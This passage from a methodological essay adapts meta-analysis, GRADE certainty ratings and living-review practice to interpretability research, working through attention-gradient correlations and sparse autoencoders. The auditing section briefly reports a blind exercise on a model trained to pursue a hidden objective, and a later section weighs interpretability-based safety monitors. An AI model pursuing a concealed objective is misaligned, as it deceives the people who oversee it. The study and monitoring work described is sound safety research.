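The larger estimate of τ is more believable. If τ were 0.05, the prediction interval would run from 0.23 to 0.52, and the 20 Newsgroups result would be more than five standard deviations below the average. Restricted maximum likelihood, now the default in Cochrane's software, also gives about 0.13.

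With τ at 0.13, all seven datasets get nearly equal weight and the random-effects average is 0.37. The prediction interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.74 with 5 degrees of freedom, or from 0.03 to 0.72 with 6. So attention in a new BiLSTM classifier might agree with gradients anywhere from hardly at all to quite closely.

Even this interval needs some scepticism. Six of the seven results lie between 0.37 and 0.47 and the other is 0.08, which doesn't look much like the normal distribution the interval assumes. Because the interval is symmetric, the one low result also pushes its upper limit far above anything Jain and Wallace observed. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses of seven studies and found that most methods' 95% intervals covered only 80% to 90% of the true effects on average.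 Their simulated studies had much more sampling error than these classifiers, so coverage here is probably closer to 95%. But they also found that unless there are very many studies, a single interval's coverage can be far above or below the average.

The calculation would have been more useful to a developer in 2019 than either paper's title. The abstract of "Attention is not Explanation" describes attention as frequently uncorrelated with gradients, but the typical dataset here shows a modest correlation and one shows almost none. Nobody could safely assume either result for a new classifier without testing it.

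### Why I² is almost always high

The I² of 99.8% mostly reflects how many texts each classifier was tested on, so it doesn't by itself rule out pooling. When the studies have similar standard errors, I² is roughly τ² / (τ² + s²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies and s is the typical standard error. Suppose a method's true success rate varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If researchers test each model on 100 prompts, the standard error is also about 5 points and I² is about 50%. With 10,000 prompts per model, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points and I² rises to 99%, even though the models differ just as much.

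Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, used 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks to show that I² rises as trials become more precise. When they simulated trials with 64 times the precision, I² rose from 18.6% to 96.0%, while their estimates of τ² fluctuated between 0.008 and 0.028 with no similar rise. They advise reviewers to base the decision to pool on whether the heterogeneity matters in practice, and to judge this using τ because it is on the same scale as the outcome. Interpretability reviewers could follow this advice by stating in their protocol how large τ can be before an average stops being useful, rather than setting a cut-off for I², which would rule out almost every meta-analysis in the field.

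The seven classifiers in the example processed 10,489 texts, but each trained model should count only once. The confidence interval for the average then runs from about 0.25 to 0.50, roughly 70 times as wide as the fixed-effect interval.

Medical reviewers also struggle to estimate heterogeneity from few studies. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites three summaries of Cochrane's reviews, which report medians of 7, 6 and 3 studies per meta-analysis. A typical interpretability review would probably have no more independent models than these meta-analyses had studies, even if it had far more data.

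### How two exclusions remove most of the variation

Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded AG News and 20 Newsgroups because their classifiers did almost as well with uniform attention. If reviewers excluded them here, the standard deviation between datasets would fall from 0.13 to 0.04, and the prediction interval would narrow to between 0.28 and 0.56. Attention would then seem to have a consistent, moderate correlation with gradients. I² would still be 99.8% despite the smaller variation between datasets, which is another reason to distrust I².

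Wiegreffe and Pinter had a sensible reason for the exclusions, and they did not choose it to make the correlations look consistent. But that reason does not explain the heterogeneity. AG News, where attention contributed least, has a typical correlation of 0.42. The whole reduction in heterogeneity comes from excluding 20 Newsgroups.

The choice of which datasets to exclude was also close. Learned attention raised the F1 score by 0.004 on AG News, 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.009 on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter called SST borderline and kept it. If reviewers had required a gain of at least 0.005, they would have excluded only AG News, and the standard deviation would have been 0.14. Changing an eligibility rule by a few thousandths can therefore change whether the evidence looks consistent, so reviewers have to set the rule before they see the correlations.

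Deeks and colleagues advise against excluding studies based on their results. Reviewers can nearly always find some feature that sets an outlying study apart, so finding one is a poor reason to remove the study. If reviewers think of a good reason after seeing the results, they can report the analysis with and without the study.

### Subgroups and meta-regression

Explaining heterogeneity is usually more valuable than averaging over it. In a subgroup analysis, reviewers divide the studies by some characteristic and test whether the average effects differ. In the attention dispute, encoder type is an obvious characteristic to test. On the same seven datasets and for the same class, the correlations averaged 0.71 with the feedforward encoder and 0.37 with the BiLSTM. Encoder type accounts for about three-quarters of the variance among the 14 results.

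The usual test for subgroup differences assumes that the subgroups are independent, but here both encoders processed the same texts. It is better to subtract one correlation from the other within each dataset. The average difference is 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.45), and all seven differences favour the feedforward encoder. This is unusually good evidence for a subgroup effect, since differences between datasets cannot explain it. In most reviews, different teams would have tested the two encoders on different tasks, and reviewers could not tell whether the encoder, the team or the task explained the results.

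Reviewers need to test the difference between two subgroups directly. A common mistake is to conclude that they differ because one shows a statistically significant effect and the other does not, when the second may just contain less data.

Meta-regression extends the idea to characteristics that vary by degree, such as model size:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the characteristic, β₁ is the change in the effect per unit of xᵢ, uᵢ is the unexplained heterogeneity, and eᵢ is sampling error. Deeks and colleagues generally advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and the attention data illustrate why. Attention might agree better with gradients when the classifier benefits more from learned attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured that benefit on six of the seven datasets. In an unweighted line fitted to the six points, the correlation rises by 0.027 for each extra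 0.01 of F1. Without 20 Newsgroups, the estimated rise is only 0.010, so that one dataset accounts for most of the apparent relationship.

Dataset characteristics also tend to occur together. The two datasets with by far the longest texts, at around 2,000 words each, both consist of hospital discharge summaries. If correlations differed in long texts, reviewers could not separate the effect of length from that of medical writing. A relationship between datasets also may not hold within each one. Datasets with longer texts could have higher average correlations even if, within every dataset, the longer texts had lower ones.

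Interpretability researchers can avoid some of these problems more easily than medical researchers, because they can run an experiment to test a doubtful comparison between studies. For example, they can cut the same texts to several lengths, or train both encoders on each dataset, as Jain and Wallace did.

### Several results from one model

Interpretability papers often report many results that are not independent. Jain and Wallace give a correlation for each class, so the seven BiLSTM classifiers provide 14 results. The two results from each classifier are similar (e.g. 0.40 and 0.38 on SST, 0.08 and 0.13 on 20 Newsgroups). Their correlation within classifiers is about 0.92, so each pair provides as much information as about 2 / (1 + 0.92), or 1.04, independent results. If reviewers treated all 14 as independent, they would calculate a standard error of 0.031 for the average, when it should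 be about 0.044.

McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, recommend letting only one result from each independent unit into a synthesis. This is simple, and it works well if the protocol states which result to take. It also throws information away. A multilevel model keeps everything and estimates the variation at each level:

yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

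In this formula, μ is the overall average, uⱼ is how far trained model j's average is from μ, vᵢⱼ is how far result i is from that model's average, and eᵢⱼ is sampling error. Reviewers can add levels for the dataset, the model family or the research team.

The model can only separate sources of variation that the researchers varied separately. Jain and Wallace published results for one BiLSTM per dataset, so we can't tell whether 20 Newsgroups is an unusual dataset or its classifier came from an unusual training run. Several training runs on each dataset would answer this. The model also estimates variation at the higher levels poorly when there are few units, so we can learn very little about how much research teams differ from a review that includes only three.

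### The objection to mixing unlike things

Deeks and colleagues argue that combining apples and oranges, as critics often accuse meta-analysis of doing, is a problem if people care about apples and oranges separately, but may not be if the question is about fruit. Henderson and Brunskill suggest a similarly broad question for machine learning, namely whether batch normalisation, a common training technique, tends to improve results across many contexts, and by how much. An engineer choosing a default setting might well want to know the average effect.

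The critics would be right about an average across both encoders in the attention data. That average is 0.54, but none of the 14 results lies between 0.47 and 0.65, so it doesn't describe any classifier that Jain and Wallace trained. It would also change if the reviewers happened to find more studies of one encoder than of the other.

Higgins and colleagues call effects exchangeable if reviewers expect them to be similar but have no grounds for predicting which will be larger. Reviewers can then treat the effects as coming from one distribution. Reviewers who understand how a BiLSTM mixes information between words would expect its correlations to be lower, so results from the two encoders are not exchangeable. Results from different datasets with the same encoder might be. Studies that test different kinds of claim are even further from exchangeable, because probe accuracy and the effect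 of an ablation don't estimate the same thing.

Pooling cannot correct a flaw that the studies share. A random-effects average is accurate only if the studies' biases roughly cancel out, and Deeks and colleagues consider this unlikely. For instance, if every team tests its probes without a proper null control, the errors will probably all be in the same direction, and a larger meta-analysis will only narrow the confidence interval around a wrong estimate.

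However, declining to calculate an average does not avoid the problem. McKenzie and Brennan point out that arguments against pooling diverse studies apply equally to other ways of combining them. A reviewer who reads 20 dissimilar studies and writes that the evidence is mixed has also combined them, using weights that nobody can check. Large differences between models are normal in interpretability, so reviewers will often do best to report τ and a prediction interval for each well-defined group and give the averages less prominence.

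### Synthesis without pooling

Sometimes reviewers cannot calculate a sensible average. The attention studies report rank correlations, shares of decisions that change, F1 scores and mutual information, and no formula converts one into another. Many circuit studies test a single model, so they give no standard error for variation between models.

This is common in medicine too. Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, estimate that 32% of health-related reviews of interventions contain no meta-analysis. Many call their approach "narrative synthesis" without explaining how they reached their conclusions. The SWiM guideline lists nine things for such reviews to report:

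1. how they grouped the studies, and why
2. the common measure they used for each outcome
3. how they combined the results
4. any rule for giving some studies priority
5. how they looked for reasons why results differed
6. how they judged the certainty of the evidence
7. how they chose and ordered the tables and graphs
8. what they found for each comparison, and which studies contributed
9. the limitations of the synthesis

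For the attention literature, the first and fourth items would matter most. Reviewers could group the results by encoder and kind of test, and prioritize erasure experiments because these come closest to showing what the classifier relied on. They would have to state both choices in the protocol.

Methods that need less data also answer weaker questions, as the 14 attention results show:

| Method | Question it answers | BiLSTM | Feedforward |
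|---|---|---|---|
| Random-effects meta-analysis | What is the average, and how much do true effects vary? | 0.37; prediction interval 0.01 to 0.74 | 0.71; prediction interval 0.54 to 0.88 |
| Summary of effect sizes | What is the range of observed effects? | Median 0.42; range 0.08 to 0.47 | Median 0.69; range 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Combining p-values | Is there an effect in at least one study? | Yes | Yes |
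| Counting directions | Is there any evidence of an effect? | Yes, 7 of 7 positive | Yes, 7 of 7 positive |

The last two methods give the same answer for both encoders and miss the most important finding in the data. They are legitimate, but they suit questions about whether an effect exists, and the attention dispute was about its size. The median and range are much more informative, need no standard errors, and may be the best available option for many interpretability reviews.

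McKenzie and Brennan reject outright the popular practice of counting how many studies found a statistically significant effect. Suppose a method works, but each of 20 small studies has only a 30% chance of detecting this. About six will report a significant effect, and a reader who goes by the majority will conclude that the method does not work. With 200 such studies, about 60 will report a significant effect, and the reader will be even more certain of the wrong conclusion.

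When the tests are large, counting significant results can mislead in the opposite direction. For the BiLSTM, Jain and Wallace found a statistically significant correlation between attention and gradients in 99% of CNN news articles and 59% of texts in the SST class in the table above. A vote count would favour the news articles, but their average correlation was only 0.20, compared with 0.40 on SST. Jain and Wallace point out that the share of significant results largely depends on text length. The news articles averaged 761 words and the SST sentences 19, and a weak correlation is easier to detect in a long text.

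Reviewers can slip into vote counting without noticing when they write that "most studies found" an effect. If they can only offer a count, they should count effects by direction regardless of statistical significance, include each independent model only once, and list the effect sizes beside the count wherever the studies report them.

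## Rating certainty: the case of sparse autoencoders

After combining the studies, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence. Many medical reviewers do this with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a hard test for GRADE because enthusiasm for SAEs peaked in 2024, several negative results followed in 2025, and papers since then disagree about how much those results proved.

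### How GRADE works

GRADE rates certainty at four levels. High certainty means the true effect is very probably close to the review's estimate, and moderate certainty means it is probably close. Low certainty means the true effect may well be substantially different from the estimate, and very low certainty means it probably is.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one level for a serious problem or two for a very serious one. They can also raise it, mostly for observational studies. Most of the reasons carry over to experiments on models, with some changes:

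| Reason | In medicine | In experiments on models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower: risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran or reported the studies | Keep, but check null controls and interventions instead of random assignment |
| Lower: inconsistency | Results differ and nobody can explain why | Keep, but judge the size of the differences, because I² is almost always high |
| Lower: indirectness | Different patients, or a stand-in outcome such as blood pressure instead of strokes | Apply more strictly: small open models stand in for deployed ones, and benchmark scores for the property of interest |
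| Lower: imprecision | Too few patients | Count trained models, not prompts |
| Lower: publication bias | Disappointing studies are probably missing | Keep, but rely on signs other than funnel plots |
| Raise: large effect | Bias alone could hardly produce it | Only if the effect is large compared with a null control |
| Raise: dose-response | Larger doses have larger effects | Seldom, because any strong enough interference changes a model's output |
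| Raise: opposing biases | The likely biases would all have hidden the effect | Keep |

The starting level needs the biggest change. Nearly every experiment on a model would start at high if control over the treatment were all that mattered. A better rule is to start evidence at high when researchers tested the claim itself against a suitable comparison, and at low when they only observed something that would be expected if the claim were true.

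### What an SAE does

A network's activations at one position in a text form a long list of numbers, x. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more concepts than this list has numbers, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. An SAE is an attempt to separate them. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, z₁ to zₘ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x approximately:

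x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here dⱼ is the direction that belongs to feature j. In the standard design, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

where the first term penalises errors in rebuilding x and the second penalises active features. Nothing in this formula requires the features to be understandable, to match anything the network uses or to be good for any practical purpose. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence and its own rating.

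The early results were mostly demonstrations. In 2023, researchers found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology in small language models. Researchers soon trained SAEs on GPT-4 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model studied in the paper Casper had made predictions about. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

Comparisons with other methods were rare. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) identified only a few cases in which SAEs had helped with a practical task. Researchers had used them to remove bias from a classifier, to find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and to stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code). Each study examined one example in detail, and some had stronger baselines than others.

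### Whether people can understand the features

In the usual test, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. If half of the new passages activate it, guessing would score 0.5. Trained SAEs do well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports an average of 0.90, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 0.84 for a widely used SAE from Google DeepMind.

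Korznikov and colleagues tested how much these scores depend on what an SAE learns by training three partly random versions. In one, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, each direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each feature, stayed random. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a probe could use only one feature, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on causal editing, which tests whether changing some features makes a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

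These summary figures flatter the random versions, because they take the best version on each test:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

*Results from Korznikov and colleagues for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, averaged over three training runs.*

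The version that matched the trained SAE on editing was clearly worse at probing, while another came close on probing but was far worse at editing. The gaps were smaller in some other settings. On Llama-3-8B, for example, keeping the directions near random values lowered the score by only 0.014 on each test. Across all settings, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three training runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

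The version kept near random values could also still learn a great deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a real feature of the network, while two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31, reduced the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

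A direct rebuttal of the random baselines is hard to find, but Chanin's audit helps to interpret them. Chanin scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds and calculated that two interpretability scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is larger than that, but it could still come from differences between training runs, because Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability in only one run. Even if the gap is real, the partly random SAEs achieved about 93% of the trained SAEs' improvement over guessing.

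So the features are understandable, but this is poor evidence that an SAE has revealed how a network works. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that one reason is that, with tens of thousands of features, some will match recognisable topics by chance.

### Whether the features match the model's own units

Nobody knows the true units of a real language model, so the most direct tests use artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on them. When every feature was equally common, a design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in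 real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%. All four mainly found the most common features.

Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's success an artefact of the artificial set-up, because partly random TopK SAEs did about as well as trained ones on real activations. But that argument relies on the same benchmarks they had shown to be poor at detecting real features. TopK also came closest to the true features on a second artificial dataset, in which features were correlated. TopK may therefore be better than they conclude, though nobody has shown that it recovers the units of a real model.

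If SAEs found a model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same model should find mostly the same features. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features strictly matched, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes had higher interpretability scores. Standard scores can therefore level off long before the features stabilize.

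A more charitable explanation is that two SAEs may divide up the same region of the space in different ways. This would fit the evidence, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, that unstable features carry little information and fall in the same small regions each time. If so, SAEs do find real structure, but the individual features that researchers label and amplify would still not be the model's units. Some researchers have argued again that individual neurons are those units.

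Better benchmarks could help, but Chanin concluded that two of the standard ones should not be used at all. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the features for one category harms only the probe for that category. In its usual setting, the score had a correlation of −0.03 with how well SAEs recovered known features in artificial data. In a setting that removed more features, the score fell as real SAEs trained for longer. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading clue. It ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed at a time, its score had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

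A third benchmark, a version of probing that uses 113 datasets, was the most reliable, but it separated variants of one design poorly. Chanin could not check the interpretability score against known features, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

### Probing

Kantamneni and colleagues used the same 113 datasets to test whether SAEs improve probes. They expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, such as scarce training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test examples that differ from the training examples.

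They simulated an engineer who picks whichever of five ordinary kinds of probe does best on validation data, then measures its performance on new data. They then added SAE probes to the options. This design prevents a few lucky wins for SAEs from counting as an advantage. With plentiful, balanced data, the engineer would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Scarce data and unbalanced classes did not change the conclusion. With wrong labels, which make validation data unreliable, a direct comparison with logistic regression (one of the ordinary probes) also showed no benefit from SAEs. On eight datasets with unfamiliar test examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

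In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had also produced disappointing results on a safety-relevant probing task, and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. Reviewers should not count this result as fully independent confirmation, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-authored both reports.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations to make its output more about some concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this for 500 concepts. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. On average, prompting scored 0.894 and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, scored 0.615. Difference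 in means, a simple method that subtracts the average activations on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, scored 0.239. SAEs scored 0.165.

Later papers argue that Wu and colleagues used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model write about it. The two rarely coincide. A feature that responds to the word "primary", for instance, may only make the model repeat "school" when researchers amplify it. Arad and colleagues therefore kept only the features with a strong effect on output:

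| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues measured it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues measured it, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with the strongest effect on output | 0.546 | 0.470 |

*Scores from Wu and colleagues and, for the last two rows, Arad and colleagues.*

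The improvement is large, but the filter explains only part of it. At layer 31, three-quarters of the gain came before any filtering, so that part probably comes from differences in how the two teams applied the steering. Each concept in AxBench belongs to a particular SAE feature, so removing weak features seems to remove the concepts that SAEs handle badly. The other methods' scores still cover all 500 concepts, so a fair comparison would rescore those methods on the concepts that remain.

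Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to concepts using posts and their user-assigned tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept up to 50 of the best matches. SAE steering then came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, although prompting was still better. Their concepts differed from AxBench's and were often simpler, which also improved the prompting scores. They mistakenly criticized AxBench for using a single steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept.

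Both papers provide good evidence that some SAE features steer well. But an engineer usually starts with a concept and needs to know whether the SAE has a good feature for it. Choosing features with labelled examples also gives up the main attraction of SAEs, which is that they need no labels. For example, in AxBench's test of concept detection, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, SAEs scored 0.695 with their existing labels and 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the features. Counting the words in the text scored 0.914, and difference in means, which needs the same labelled examples, scored 0.942.

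Steering results also show that an interpretability score is a poor stand-in for usefulness. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and found a rank correlation of 0.298 between interpretability and steering performance. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's next-word probabilities, steering improved by about 53% over the method of Arad and colleagues, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

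Researchers are still looking for the best way to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) use how crowded features' directions are to partly predict which features will be easy to steer, before running the model. If one of these methods works on concepts that other people chose, the verdict on steering could change.

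### Auditing

An auditor looks for problems that nobody has specified in advance. SAEs should have an advantage here, because they produce a list of candidate features without labelled examples, whereas someone who trains a probe has to know what to look for.

The best-known test is a blind exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three found it, using SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour and searches of the training data. This is encouraging, and the researchers who trained the model knew the right answer, which is rare in interpretability. But the exercise was not designed to measure what SAEs added to the other tools.

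Kantamneni and colleagues did make such a comparison on a less ambitious task, which was to find misleading patterns and poor-quality data in datasets. SAE features looked promising at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results.

### Illustrative ratings

The ratings below are illustrative. One rater made them using a selection of papers, not a full search. Each rating applies to the conclusion in its row, which is sometimes negative.

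| Conclusion | Start | Lowered for | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can understand most features of a trained SAE | High | Indirectness: language models, not people, tested the descriptions | Moderate |
| Most features of an SAE are not the model's own units | High | Indirectness: the direct tests used artificial data. Inconsistency: recovery ranged from almost nothing to 99.9% | Low |
| Adding SAEs does not improve on ordinary probes | High | Imprecision: many datasets but few models | Moderate |
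| Prompting steers better than SAEs | High | Indirectness: small models, and a language model as judge | Moderate |
| SAEs steer worse than other simple ways of changing activations | High | Inconsistency: the choice of features can reverse the result. Risk of bias: later papers changed the set of concepts | Low |
| SAEs help auditors find problems that simpler methods miss | Low | Imprecision: a handful of cases. Publication bias: failed audits may go unreported | Very low |

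A single rating for SAEs would be useless, since someone could accept every row and still use SAEs for some tasks. The auditing claim is rated very low because hardly anyone has tested it properly, not because it is probably false.

Some of these judgements were close. The steering ratings stay unchanged because AxBench's biases work in both directions. AxBench took its concepts from the SAEs' own lists of features, which should have helped SAEs and might lead a reviewer to raise the ratings. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels on those lists were often shallow, which would have hurt SAEs.

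### What a safety decision needs

In GRADE, the strength of a recommendation is a separate judgement that does not depend on certainty alone. A medical panel may strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if patients would otherwise probably die. It may also recommend against a modestly helpful treatment because low-certainty evidence suggests a catastrophic side effect.

AI developers can encounter both situations with the same tool. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company already runs monitors based on interpretability tools in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

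It can be reasonable to use a monitor and still refuse to depend on it. Let p be the probability that the monitor works, B the net benefit of using it if it does, and C the net harm of using it if it does not. Using it is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that other safeguards stop 90 of every 100 dangerous actions, that a working monitor would catch half of the remaining ten, and that its false alarms do as much harm as missing half an action. As an extra layer, the monitor then has a net benefit equal to stopping 4.5 actions if it works and a net harm equal to missing 0.5 if it does not, so it is worth using if p, the probability that it works, is above 10%. Now suppose that a company would release a risky model only because it has the monitor, and that a release with a broken monitor would do 20 times as much harm as a release with a working one would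 do good. The release is then justified only if p is above about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show why low-certainty evidence may justify adding the monitor as an extra layer when even moderate-certainty evidence would be too little to justify the release.

Waiting for better evidence also has a downside, because the model runs without the monitor in the meantime. If the monitor only supplements other safeguards, it usually makes sense to switch it on and collect the evidence while it runs. The main danger is that staff begin to trust it and relax the other safeguards, making it the primary defence without anyone having decided that it should be. A company considering a release has a stronger reason to wait, since it can hold the model back until the evidence is good enough.

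The direction of a finding also matters. If an SAE reveals an alarming feature, auditors can check it by other means, so a false lead wastes little more than their time. Finding nothing alarming is much weaker evidence of safety, because SAEs mostly missed the rare features in the artificial tests, and a dangerous behaviour that seldom occurs may well depend on a rare feature.

None of the ratings for SAEs applies directly to Anthropic's monitors, which need their own review. That review would need to measure how many planted or confirmed cases of misbehaviour the monitors catch that other safeguards miss, at a stated false-alarm rate, on the model now in use. It would not have to show that the monitors describe the model's true units. Ideally, someone outside the company would do the measuring. The team's own verdict cannot replace those figures, but it deserves some weight because a company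 has little to gain from understating the reliability of its monitors.

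## Keeping a review up to date

A certainty rating reflects only the studies available at the time of the last search. Reviewers who rated the evidence on SAEs in mid-2024 and stopped searching then would have missed most of the negative results. In a living review, reviewers repeat the search on a schedule and revise their conclusions by rules they set in advance.

### How a living review runs

*The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026) is a living review about tools for living reviews. Its reviewers searched nine databases up to 2 April 2025, then subscribed to monthly alerts from five of them. Two people screened each record independently, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers planned to consider retiring the review after 12 months if the evidence had become conclusive, the question no longer mattered for any decision, no new eligible studies had appeared, or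 the funding had run out. The first version came out in 2026, at least nine months after its database search, so even a living review can be out of date when it is published.

Reviewers also need rules for when a new study should reopen a conclusion, because most new studies should not. In an interpretability review, they could reopen a conclusion when:

- new results move the pooled estimate across a threshold in the protocol, such as the ten percentage points in the protocol for erasing hidden states
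- someone finds a fault in a measure or control that several included studies share
- researchers withdraw, correct or reinterpret an included study
- the developer replaces the model that the decision is about

The second trigger probably matters more in interpretability than in medicine. Randomised networks, for example, cast doubt on many saliency maps at once.

Each version of the review should have a number, the date of its last search, and a list of the studies and conclusions that changed, with reasons. Old versions should stay online. A company that relied on version 3 when it released a model can then check whether version 5 still supports that decision.

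A lack of new studies is a weak reason to treat a question as settled, because researchers may have lost interest. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from breaking models down completely into interpretable parts, towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. If other teams follow, studies of whether SAE features are a model's own units may stop before the question is answered. Reviewers should then mark the question as unresolved and no longer updated.

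### Why repeated testing misleads

If a method has no effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If reviewers repeat the test after each equal-sized batch of new data, and report an effect the first time p falls below 0.05, the chance rises to about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Five tests on unrelated data would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The chance is lower for the repeated tests because each one includes all the earlier data, so their results tend to agree.

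Sequential methods correct for repeated testing by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With five planned looks, reviewers can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring p below about 0.016 every time (Pocock's method). The O'Brien–Fleming method is instead very strict early on and relaxes later. It requires p below about 0.001 at the second look and 0.041 at the fifth, so the final analysis is almost as sensitive as an ordinary test.

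Both methods assume that reviewers know how many looks there will be. More flexible versions let them spread the 5% over the total amount of data they expect to need. That total is hard to estimate in interpretability because it depends on the number of trained models and how much the true effect varies between them.

Another approach lets reviewers check the results as often as they like. Suppose they compare a new monitor with an old one on each new model, and expect the new one to win half the comparisons if it is no better and 75% if it is better. They start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for every win and by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for every loss. If the new monitor is no better, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight straight wins would be enough to pass that threshold, with a score of 25.6. A single one-sided test planned in advance would need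 only five straight wins (p = 0.03), so being able to check at any time requires three more models.

These corrections don't help if teams publish only their successful results. Cochrane also advises against using sequential methods for the main analysis in most updated reviews, partly because reviewers don't control when new trials start or stop. Repeated testing is a less serious problem if reviewers report an estimate and its uncertainty at every update, rather than announcing a discovery as soon as p falls below 0.05.

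### The dispute over single neurons

A neuron in a language model produces one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the model's running state. Researchers generally thought most neurons mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Two 2023 studies found the same difficulty in language models. In one, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the other, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

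The usual explanation was superposition, the overlapping storage of concepts that SAEs are meant to untangle.

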